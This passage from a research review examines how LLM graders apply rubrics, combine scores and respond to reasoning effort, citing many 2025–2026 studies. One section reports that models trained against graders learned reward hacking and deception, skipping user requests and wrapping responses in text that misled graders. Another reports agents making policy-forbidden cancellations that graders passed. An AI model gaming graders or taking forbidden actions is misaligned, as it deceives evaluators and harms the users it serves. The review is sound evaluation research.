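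Graders can be too literal about a feature's label, but a second test in the same study found that they can also be too generous about whether the feature works. In each of 502 cases, the grader judged whether a page could perform a specific task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which saw only the page's code, recognised 90% of the tasks that worked, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it also accepted about 44% of those that did not. It could find code that looked relevant but could not run it. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operated the pages, wrongly accepted only about 19% of the tasks that did not work, but it recognised just 70% of those that did because it sometimes failed to operate the page properly.

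Specific criteria help people agree. When Li and colleagues asked two experts which of two websites was better, allowing ties, the experts agreed on 65% of 100 pairs. With a detailed rubric, agreement on a set of 50 pairs was 92%. Most of the improvement came from ties, since agreement without them rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%. But when the researchers had a model write test plans for each site, some plans were so detailed that a harmless difference in implementation caused a failure.

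Language models can also apply specific criteria well. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 tasks built from "skills", written guides that teach an agent a professional workflow. A model drafted the criteria, and two experts then split compound criteria into single checks, removed trivial formatting rules and gave each check explicit conditions for passing and failing. The grader was GPT-5.5, a reasoning-trained model, set to "xhigh" reasoning effort.

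The researchers compared the grader's decisions with human judgments on 50 tasks attempted by one agent, Claude Opus 4.8. The grader matched the human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. Two separate runs of the grader disagreed with the human judgments on 3.6% and 3.4% of these decisions, about as often as they disagreed with each other (3.3%).

The agreement is strong, but the test does not isolate the effect of reasoning because it included no non-reasoning grader. GPT-5.5 had also run every stage of the pipeline that produced the tasks and draft criteria. The researchers excluded GPT models from the agents they tested because the tasks might favour them. GPT-5.5's role in producing the tasks and draft criteria could also have helped it interpret the criteria as a grader.

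Criteria that describe a mistake are harder to apply. In MA-Bench, 12% of the items describe something a brief should not do, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and these items "pass" when the brief makes the mistake. The rule to fail anything not clearly satisfied therefore favours the brief on these items, because an unclear mistake counts as absent.

The output format has the opposite effect. The grader lists only the items that fail, and the software counts every unlisted item as passed. If the grader overlooks a negative item, the brief loses marks for a mistake it may not have made. Four trained planners graded a sample of items. On the 22 items that described the most serious mistakes, the majority of planners found the mistake 9% of the time, while the grader found it 45% of the time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reversed meaning of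 "pass", and they corrected thirteen items before grading the benchmark itself. Counting unlisted items as passed may also have contributed.

### Part marks and all-or-nothing scoring

Once the grader has judged each criterion, the verdicts have to become a score. Let r₁, r₂, …, rₖ be the verdicts on k criteria, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Li and colleagues calculated two scores for each SkillForgeBench task:

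loose score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k
strict score = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

The loose score gives partial credit, while the strict score is 1 only if every criterion passes. On the criteria for completing the task, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average loose score of 85.7% but a strict score of 40.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 70.0% and 12.6%. The researchers prefer the strict score because a person has to step in whenever a requirement is unmet.

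For a given accuracy on individual criteria, all-or-nothing scoring also produces more false fails and fewer false passes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of satisfied criteria, and these errors are independent. A perfect run with eight criteria then has a 15% chance of failing (1 − 0.98⁸), while a run with two unmet criteria passes only if the grader wrongly passes both.

SkillForgeBench also used a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to grade runs from the 50-task sample. The table shows the completion scores that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave three agents with access to the skills.

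| Agent | Loose, GPT-5.5 | Loose, Sonnet 5.5 | Strict, GPT-5.5 | Strict, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 73.4% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 66.2% | 20% | 8% |

The two graders' loose scores for Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 4 points, but their strict scores differed by 22. Humans judged that 27 of the 50 runs (54%) met every criterion, as the strict score requires. Sonnet 5.5 passed only 15 runs, so it must have failed at least 12 of those 27. Both graders ranked the three agents in the same order, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than any single strict score.

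A generous reading of each criterion can coexist with a harsh way of combining them. In KWBench, every task has five mandatory criteria, and failing any one of them gives a score of zero. An answer that passes all five scores at least 0.40, and two further groups of five criteria supply the rest:

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of "good-to-have" criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of "ideal" criteria met)

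The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed all the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks, even though the grader did not require exact wording. Answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria.

Maloo defends the zero with the example of a performance plan for a disruptive engineer who once sued an employer. If a goal in the plan depends on colleagues' cooperation, the engineer can later claim that they refused to help. One such goal could undermine the whole plan in court, so a score that averaged in the plan's other merits would overstate its value. This argument works when failing any mandatory criterion would ruin the result. It is weaker when some of the criteria concern layout or reporting style, as they do in SkillForgeBench's strict score.

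MA-Bench gives a brief partial credit for the items it satisfies, but no partial credit for effort on an item it fails. Each item is scored all-or-nothing, and the total is a weighted sum. A critically important item is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2, and mistakes subtract 5 or 9.

### Predicting success and certifying it

The rule a grader uses to reach a verdict can change how agents compare, even when the rubric stays the same. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang and colleagues tested this on 300 web tasks that two agents, one based on Qwen2.5-VL and the other on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had both attempted. Graders answered one of two questions about each run. For "prediction", they judged whether the agent had succeeded and had to choose the more likely answer if the record did not settle the matter. For "certification", they judged whether the record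 supported success. The success criteria, evidence and yes-or-no format were the same for both questions.

Three models graded every run twice under each question, and the researchers averaged the verdicts. All three saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the last screenshot. In a second version, two of them also saw up to two earlier screenshots. The table shows how many percentage points higher Claude's success rate was than Qwen's.

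| Grader | Screenshots | Lead under prediction | Lead under certification | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Last only | 8.33 | 1.33 | 7.00 (3.67 to 10.50) |
| Astra | Up to three | 7.00 | 3.33 | 3.67 (0.50 to 7.00) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Last only | 6.00 | 4.83 | 1.17 (−2.33 to 4.83) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to three | 7.17 | 3.83 | 3.33 (0.17 to 6.67) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Last only | 9.50 | 7.50 | 2.00 (−1.17 to 5.33) |

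Claude's lead shrank in every row and almost disappeared in one, where Astra saw only the last screenshot. The reductions for Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 with the last screenshot could be chance, because their intervals include zero. Claude stayed ahead in every row, so the ranking alone does not show that its lead shrank.

Certification lowered both agents' scores, but by different amounts. With Astra and one screenshot, Claude's rate fell from 26.67% to 14.50%, while Qwen's fell from 18.33% to 13.17%. Wang and colleagues investigated the difference by giving Astra a third possible verdict, "unresolved".

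| Agent | Supported success | Supported failure | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 62.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.0% | 74.3% | 12.7% |

Claude and Qwen had nearly the same share of demonstrated successes, but Claude had fewer demonstrated failures and almost twice as many unresolved runs. A grader predicting the outcome has to label each unresolved run a success or a failure, while a grader certifying success counts them all as not successful. If the supported verdicts are right, Claude's true success rate could be from 14.3% to 37.5%, and Qwen's from 13.0% to 25.7%. These ranges overlap, so the supported verdicts alone cannot establish which agent was better.

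The effect persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, and it also appeared with other agents. Under Astra, the leads of Claude, Qwen and GPT-4o over an agent based on Llama 3.3 all shrank. Under Sonnet 4.5, the pattern was weaker and a few gaps between agents grew. No single correction for strictness would therefore convert certification scores into prediction scores.

The reference labels do not establish which lead is right either. Claude leads by 10.67 points according to human experts' labels, but by only 0.67 points according to the benchmarks' own programmed checks. Astra's prediction figure is closer to the experts' figure, and its certification figure is closer to that of the checks. This closeness does not show that either question gives more accurate verdicts on individual runs, because errors on the two agents can cancel out in the difference between their scores.

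### General instructions to be strict or lenient

Telling a grader to be strict or lenient, without changing the criteria, may have little effect when the task leaves no room for interpretation. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as graders of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The grader saw a correct reference answer and decided whether a student model's answer was right. The researchers then gave the best graders six system prompts, including "Strict" and "Lenient" versions.

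The accuracy of these graders varied by at most 0.55% across the six prompts. The reference answer probably explains much of this stability, because a grader that can compare two numbers sees few unclear cases where it could be strict or lenient. Accuracy can also stay the same when strictness changes. The test used single answers, so it does not show that graders of agent transcripts would be equally stable.

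Instructions had more effect on MA-Bench, where the grader must decide whether a passage of prose makes a particular point. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared two versions of the scoring rule against the majority view of the four planners. The stricter version produced verdicts closer to the majority view (kappa of 0.54 against 0.46). However, the comparison used only 164 verdicts, and the planners agreed only modestly with one another (kappa of 0.42).

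A strict instruction does not necessarily make a grader stricter than people. The MA-Bench grader failed about 58% of the sampled items that described something a brief should contain, and the planners failed about 60%. The strict rule may have offset a lenient tendency in the model.

The chosen grader, OpenAI's gpt-5.6 at high reasoning effort, had to match the planners about as well as they matched one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 received the same prompt, including the same rule, but were consistently more lenient and had lower kappas with the planners, at 0.43 and 0.34. In SkillForgeBench, the alternative grader was the stricter one. An instruction that works well with one model therefore needs to be checked against human labels again when the model changes.

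### When each reading suits

A literal reading suits criteria whose exact terms matter to a person or another program. If another program will look for "summary.pdf", it can't use a report with a different name. If a customer authorised a payment of up to $100, a payment of $105 for a better product is still unauthorised. Such substitutions defeat the criterion's purpose, so grading by purpose gives the same verdict as grading by the letter.

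Literal criteria also leave less room for an agent to argue that something else was good enough. A grader that held to the original request would have failed the run in *Gaming the Judge* that ended with a contact form instead of a hotel. But it would also fail valid solutions that the rubric's author did not foresee, such as the "Presentation" rating. This would most affect an agent that solves problems in unusual ways.

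A literal standard is fair only if the agent had access to it. SkillForgeBench also tested agents without the skills that its criteria came from. Without the skill, Claude Opus 4.8 met 87.5% of the criteria about producing the required deliverable, down from 89.2% with it. Its score on criteria about the structure of the output fell further, from 88.9% to 81.5%, and its strict score fell from 40.9% to 21.7%. Some of that fall reflects missing knowledge of the work itself, and some reflects conventions the agent had not seen. A low strict score without the skill therefore does not necessarily mean that a user would reject the result.

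Reading for purpose suits open-ended tasks, which have too many acceptable solutions to list in advance. It works best when the criterion states the purpose, so that the grader does not have to guess it. "Every attendee receives notice of the new time, by any channel" accepts the calendar notification without accepting everything the agent might call equivalent. KWBench adds a further safeguard by requiring an explanation in many of its criteria. For instance, an answer must explain why an earlier reform failed, not just mention that it did. The grader can then be flexible about wording and still reject answers that lack the required content.

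Giving credit for an unsuccessful attempt helps with diagnosis. Partial marks distinguish an agent that completes nine steps out of ten from one that completes none, and they show a developer which step to fix. They do not show that the user got what they asked for. If a score is supposed to mean "task completed", passing an unsuccessful attempt produces a false pass, however sensible the agent's behaviour was. Li and colleagues report loose and strict scores side by side, which keeps credit for attempts separate from task completion.

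When the evidence is unclear, the choice between certification and prediction depends on how the verdict will be used. Certification suits decisions about individual runs, such as whether to pay an invoice based on an agent's work, because a false pass causes a direct loss and a person can check the runs that don't pass. It is poor for estimating how often an agent succeeds, since it counts every gap in the record against the agent. Prediction is better for that, although its guesses may favour one agent over another. An "unresolved" verdict avoids forcing a choice and shows which runs need better evidence or a human reviewer. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, nearly a quarter of Claude's runs and an eighth of Qwen's were unresolved.

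## What reasoning training and reasoning effort change in a grader

Two graders can apply the same rubric with different strictness, and one possible reason is that they reason for different lengths of time before answering. Researchers have mostly tested this on short material, such as pairs of chatbot answers, student essays and exam answers. The results may not carry over to agent transcripts, which give a grader far more to search through.

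### Three kinds of comparison

People support claims about reasoning graders with three kinds of comparison, and these answer different questions.

An on/off comparison runs the same model with reasoning enabled and disabled. The model's size, age and training data stay the same, so a consistent difference in its verdicts comes from the reasoning. The comparison does not show what reasoning training does, because the model has had that training in both modes. The amount of reasoning in the "on" mode can also differ greatly between models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared five models on moral questions, the Claude model averaged 33 tokens of reasoning per call and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639.

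An effort comparison runs one reasoning-trained model at two or more effort settings to show whether additional reasoning is worth the extra compute. Even if low and high effort give the same verdicts, a little reasoning may be much better than none.

A model comparison sets a reasoning-trained model against a different model without that training. Users often face this choice, but the two models also differ in many other ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found large differences in strictness among twelve models that scored the same 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. On the exam's 1,000-point scale, the average scores of the most lenient and the strictest model were 219 points apart. All twelve still had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation doesn't change when a grader's scores all shift up or down by the same amount. If a reasoning-trained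 grader is stricter than a non-reasoning one, its reasoning is therefore only one possible cause.

### Switching reasoning on

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models, the largest having 4 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. The models chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Each model saw every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first answer could not raise its score.

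The researchers also tried to improve the non-reasoning mode by adding worked examples, a written rubric or a model answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model and the computation it used relative to the plain prompt.

| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0× |
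| No reasoning, seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| No reasoning, rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| No reasoning, model answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Reasoning, plain prompt | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, while seven worked examples raised it by 4.5 points and used more than four times as much computation. The two smaller models also gained about 10 points from reasoning. Almost all of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain came from the hard chat pairs and the "reasoning" pairs, which contain mathematics and code.

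On safety, a rubric worked better than reasoning. The rubric raised this model's accuracy by 11 points, while reasoning raised it by 3.5. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rubric added 13 points and reasoning added almost nothing. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judging safety means following a policy, and the rubric spelled the policy out, including what a proper refusal contains and when a refusal is excessive. The smallest model's accuracy on safety was below 50%, worse than guessing, in both the plain and reasoning modes, and the rubric lowered it further. The comparison does not include reasoning and a rubric together, so it doesn't show whether the two gains would add up.

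Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter model harder to distract. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the grader kept its verdict in 83.5% of cases with reasoning and 73.9% without. With reasoning, it also changed its verdict less often, on average, when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers or attached a well-known name to one of them. These distractions resemble the confident wording that misleads graders of agents, though none of them involved a false claim about what had happened.

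A later comparison of graders with reasoning on and off found that the benefit depends on the subject. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two other collections of answer pairs. Reasoning raised accuracy most in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge it raised accuracy little, and in some cases lowered it. In the individual cases they read, reasoning helped when the grader had to check intermediate steps, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the grader brought in irrelevant considerations.

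In these experiments, the grader chooses between two answers, so it cannot pass or fail both. The results therefore show that reasoning can help a small model tell good answers from bad ones, but not whether it makes a grader more lenient or stricter.

Reasoning has done less well in tests that require a separate verdict on each item. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judged whether a text was an attempt to manipulate an AI system. Every model had a higher F1 without thinking than with it. The models did only modest thinking, with a budget of 1,024 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models and low effort for the GPT models. The researchers counted a text as an attack when its score passed a fixed threshold of 0.5, so thinking could have lowered F1 just by making the models more or less strict.

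*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* measured how much the five models agreed with each other, because its moral questions have no agreed answers. Thinking barely changed their overall agreement (the coefficient was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

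Asking a grader to explain its verdict is a separate intervention that can be used with any model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared prompts that required an explanation before the verdict with prompts that forbade one. On the harder questions, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B often became much less consistent without the explanation. A few of the strongest models, including DeepSeek-V3, were just as consistent without it, or slightly more so.

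### Reasoning-trained models as essay markers

Results from essay marking conflict with those of Jayarao and colleagues. OpenAI's reasoning-trained o3-mini and o4-mini, both from the first half of 2025, matched expert scores less well than the older GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning training. Experts had rated the 12,100 English essays by language learners as low, medium or high. GPT-4o mini's agreement with them was 0.63 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, while the other two each reached 0.54 at best.

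The two reasoning-trained models tended to give high ratings to essays that the experts had rated medium, so their errors were mostly lenient. Much of the gap came from missing guidance. When the prompt contained only the rubric, their agreement with the experts was between 0.44 and 0.46. Adding three graded examples raised it by 0.08 to 0.10 but slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's agreement.

The reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were also less consistent when they marked the same essay repeatedly. Each model marked 900 of the essays 20 times. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when a model gives each essay the same score every time, was about 0.70 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o4-mini and 0.95 for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini ran at a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's choice of words, while the others ran at their default settings. Part of the difference must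 come from this.

The comparison was between different models, so the gap may have causes other than reasoning, and the models are several generations old. The result is still a useful warning, because o3-mini and o4-mini were much better than GPT-4o mini at mathematics and code, but they were not better at marking essays.

Results for newer models are mixed. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini models at four reasoning levels, from none or minimal to high. Across all the models, accuracy rose unevenly with the level of reasoning. The full-size GPT-5.4 improved from a kappa of 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 at low effort, then hardly changed. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, did best with no reasoning (0.75). Its kappa fell to 0.70 at low effort and recovered to 0.74 at medium and high. A user who compared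 only no reasoning with low effort would conclude that reasoning helps the large model and harms the small one.

### Low, medium and high effort

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) has the broadest comparison of reasoning effort levels so far. Ten reasoning-trained models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many fields. Each grader was given the question, the answer and the verified correct answer, and decided whether the answer was right.

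Each of the ten models graded at low effort and at medium effort, its default, with each of three prompts, making 60 graders in total. The base prompt contained a minimal instruction. The short prompt added more detail and four examples. The long prompt had detailed instructions and principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

Reasoning effort made no measurable difference on average. Accuracy was 96.5% at medium effort and 96.4% at low. Leniency, the share of a grader's errors that are false passes, was 69.2% at medium effort and 66.9% at low, a difference that chance could explain. The prompt had a much larger effect on leniency, which fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one.

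The share of a grader's errors that come from passing wrong answers is a confusing measure of leniency, because it can fall either when the grader passes fewer wrong answers or when it fails more right ones. Readers can separate these two effects using the published error totals and percentages.

| | Verdicts | Errors | False passes | False fails | Share of errors that are false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
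| Medium effort | 18,000 | 623 | 431 | 192 | 69.2% |
| Low effort | 18,000 | 644 | 431 | 213 | 66.9% |
| Base prompt | 12,000 | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short prompt | 12,000 | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long prompt | 12,000 | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The number of false passes was the same at both effort levels. Compared with the base prompt, the long prompt prevented 81 false passes but added 150 false fails, so it made the graders stricter and slightly less accurate.

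DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra account for most of the added false fails. With the long prompt, they together wrongly failed 110 answers, up from 13 with the base prompt, and wrongly passed 44, up from 41. Each model's "leniency" fell by more than 40 points, although together they caught no more of the wrong answers. Other models did catch more. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly passed 18 answers with the long prompt, down from 31, but wrongly failed 18, up from 7. The long prompt differed from the base prompt in content as well as length, so its principles or examples may have caused the change.

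The average for effort also hides differences between models. Qwen 3.8 27B became stricter at low effort, with false fails rising from 11 to 28 and false passes falling from 38 to 28. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved the other way, with false fails falling from 43 to 29. The counts are small enough that these changes could be due to chance, but the average may not apply to any particular model. The choice of model had the largest effect. False passes made up 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff note that Gemini 3.7 Flash was grading answers by another Google model and may have favoured them.

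Most of the reference labels came from the graders' own votes, which makes an effect of effort harder to detect. When at least 90% of the 60 graders agreed on an answer, the majority verdict became the label. Half of the votes came from low-effort graders and half from medium-effort ones, so a mistake common to both would have become the label. The graders were unanimous on 429 of the 600 answers, so none of them could be counted as wrong on those. A person settled the 47 answers with the least agreement, and these produced 79% of all recorded errors.

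The task may also have required little reasoning, because the graders were given the correct answer. SLMJury's graders were given it too, and their accuracy barely changed between strict and lenient instructions. Reasoning was never turned off, so the experiment does not show how the ten models would have graded without it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the same models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, with human ratings as the reference, but did not vary reasoning effort in that part of the study.

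*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) avoids the problem with the labels because people had judged all of its material. The material consists of 5,003 decisions on single criteria from seven public benchmarks of essays, chemistry answers, health advice and dialogue. Three cheaper models from major developers, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded everything at their default effort and again at high effort. The default was medium for Luna and Gemini and probably closer to high for DeepSeek.

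High effort changed each model's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine sets of material) and fell in the other 15. The only change that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons was a gain of 2.5 points for Gemini on essays by learners of English. High effort raised the cost by 25% for Luna and 108% for Gemini.

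Some individual verdicts changed at high effort, but not many more than changed when the default run was repeated. Rao and Callison-Burch did that repeat eight days later, on a tenth of the material. Luna gave its original verdict on 83.6% of the decisions in the repeat and on 83.7% at high effort. For DeepSeek, the figures were 80.4% and 78.9%. Gemini was more stable, at 97.0% and 94.0%, so high effort had a small effect on its verdicts beyond the variation between runs, but it did not clearly improve accuracy overall.

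High effort also did not correct the graders' strictness. Seven of the nine sets used graded scales, such as one to five, and on six of these all three models gave lower marks on average than people did, at either effort level. On the learners' essays, people placed 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the models placed more than about 4% there. Graders are instead too lenient when they judge whether an agent finished its task, so the direction of their error depends on what they are judging.

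One comparison in the study suggests why more reasoning may not help. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, was about as accurate as the three language models in most of the comparisons. On the mistakes about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time at default effort and 97% at high effort. The researchers would have expected about 50% if the language models' errors were independent of Jev's. They suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the rubrics, though their data cannot rule out other causes, such as similar training data. Reasoning for longer about a rubric would not reveal a convention it leaves out. None of the three language models ran with reasoning off, so this study also cannot show how they would grade without it.

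More effort may still make a grader more consistent. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), graders at different effort levels gave almost the same average scores to identical answers, over 3,456 verdicts. But when GPT-5.6 Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 0.038 to 0.026. Averaging several low-effort calls would also reduce this variation.

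In that experiment, the identity of the grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% in *LLM Judges as Raters*. The tasks and models differed, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but a precise rubric should leave less room for a model's own severity than a broad essay scale does. *RubricEval* (2026) offers some support for this, as graders differed less from one another when they reasoned and judged one criterion at a time than when they went through a whole checklist without reasoning.

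### Training models against each kind of grader

A grader's scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained can learn over thousands of attempts what the grader gets wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested reasoning and non-reasoning graders in this setting. A larger reference model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9, and they trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning graders learned to output only the score. The reasoning graders also learned to imitate the reference model's reasoning, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained three other small models to earn high scores from these graders.

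In an ordinary test, reasoning and non-reasoning graders looked almost equally good. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference model, a non-reasoning grader with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning grader with 8 billion scored 89.3.

Training models against the graders exposed a large difference between them. Models trained against a non-reasoning grader soon earned nearly the maximum score from it, while their scores from the reference model rose at first and then fell. This is known as reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning graders delayed it but did not prevent it. Rubrics that the reference model wrote for each request did not prevent it either, although they improved the grader's agreement in the ordinary test.

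Models trained on a reasoning grader earned high scores from both the grader and the reference model. But when Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the most successful one, they found that it had learned to deceive. In every case, it did not do what the user had asked and surrounded its response with misleading text that led a grader to rate the response highly.

The deception also worked on a grader that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its grader, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's harder general requests it scored only 39.1%. A second model, trained on a reasoning grader that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. Liu and colleagues rewrote the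 reference model's instructions several times to warn it of the pattern, but the reference model still failed to detect the deception.

A high score from the reference model therefore did not mean that the reasoning graders had taught anything useful. More likely, they had copied the reference model closely enough to inherit its weaknesses, so the same outputs earned undeserved high scores from both. Further tests fit this explanation. The researchers trained a reasoning grader with 4 billion parameters without showing it the reference model's reasoning. Its agreement in the ordinary test was nearly as high as before (85.1 compared with 85.9), but the models trained on it earned high scores only from that grader, not from the reference model, as had happened with the non-reasoning graders.

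Effort made a clear difference in this experiment, unlike in the comparisons by Vaugrante and Hagendorff and by Rao and Callison-Burch. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter grader on low-, medium- and high-effort reasoning from the reference model. The versions wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict, and their agreement with the reference model was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Reward hacking was most severe with the low-effort version. The comparison favours the version that reasoned most, because these were three separately trained small models rather than one model run at three settings, and because they had to match labels from a model that itself reasoned at length.

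## Reasoning and non-reasoning graders on the same agent transcripts

Only a handful of studies have compared reasoning and non-reasoning graders on agent transcripts, and some used no more than a few hundred runs. Im's study of customer-service agents gives the most detail on forbidden actions, but it compares different models. Other researchers have turned reasoning on and off in the same model, mostly to grade whether an agent finished its task. In two of these tests, reasoning helped weak graders much more than strong ones, but in a third the strongest grader gained the most.

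### A forbidden cancellation that ends politely

Im generated 2,160 runs from 90 tasks in tau2-bench, 50 set at an airline and 40 at a shop. Two agents, built on gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1, attempted each task three times under each of four conditions. The agents worked without review in one condition, while in the other three an automatic check reviewed each change to the customer database before it took effect.

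In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that company policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent should refuse, but in one run it called the cancellation tool and the database recorded the cancellation. The conversation ended politely, and the grader, gpt-4.1-mini, passed the run. The state check failed the run because the final database did not match the correct one.

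A forbidden write is a change to a database that the policy prohibits. When the agents worked freely, they made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 runs. All but two of these were in airline tasks, where the policy gives many more reasons to refuse a request.

The grader nearly always gave the same verdict when it graded a run again, but it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of runs. In nearly all the disagreements, as in the example, the grader passed a run that the state check had failed. This happened on 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed (92%). The grader failed only 17 runs that the state check had passed.

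Human labels show that when the grader and the state check disagreed, the grader was usually wrong. Two people labelled 120 of the runs for task correctness, policy compliance and database changes, without seeing any automatic verdict or knowing the correct final state. Their task correctness labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, imply that the grader wrongly passed 39.9% of runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. The state check was stricter and more accurate, wrongly passing 7.0% and wrongly failing 11.2%.

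The agent made a forbidden write in 11 of the 120 runs. The grader passed all 11, whether or not its prompt contained the policy. It had read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with the full text. The grader then passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

### Three graders, with and without the policy

Im also gave the 120 full transcripts to two stronger models from the same developer, gpt-4.1 and the reasoning-trained gpt-5.6 Sol. The table shows how many forbidden writes each grader passed and how many fully correct runs, meaning those the annotators approved on all three questions, it failed. Im does not report J, but it can be calculated from these counts by treating the forbidden writes as the bad runs and the fully correct runs as the good ones.

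| Grader | Policy in prompt | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | No | 10 | 1 | 0.07 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Yes | 11 | 0 | 0.00 |
| gpt-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 | 0.11 |
| gpt-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 | 0.04 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 | 0.25 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 | 0.27 |

The two non-reasoning graders passed nearly every run, and the policy did not improve their grading. Sol without the policy was stricter and better at telling good runs from bad. After weighting, it agreed with the human labels on task correctness in 73.7% of runs, compared with 60.4% for gpt-4.1-mini, a statistically significant difference. Sol wrongly passed 13.1% of all runs and wrongly failed 13.2%.

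Adding the policy made Sol much stricter but hardly changed J. Sol's agreement on task correctness fell to 58.0%, about what a grader would get by passing every run (56.8%).

The rise in J from 0.25 to 0.27 is too small to interpret, because a single forbidden write changes J by 0.09. The comparison can also be made with a larger set of bad runs, the 53 in which the annotators judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. These include the 11 forbidden writes and runs in which the agent omitted a required write or got its content or timing wrong. Sol caught 34 of the 53 without the policy and 51 with it, but its J, calculated with the same 55 fully correct runs, fell from 0.44 to 0.23. Without the policy, the other two graders again scored lower than Sol, at 0.10 for gpt-4.1-mini and 0.19 for gpt-4.1.

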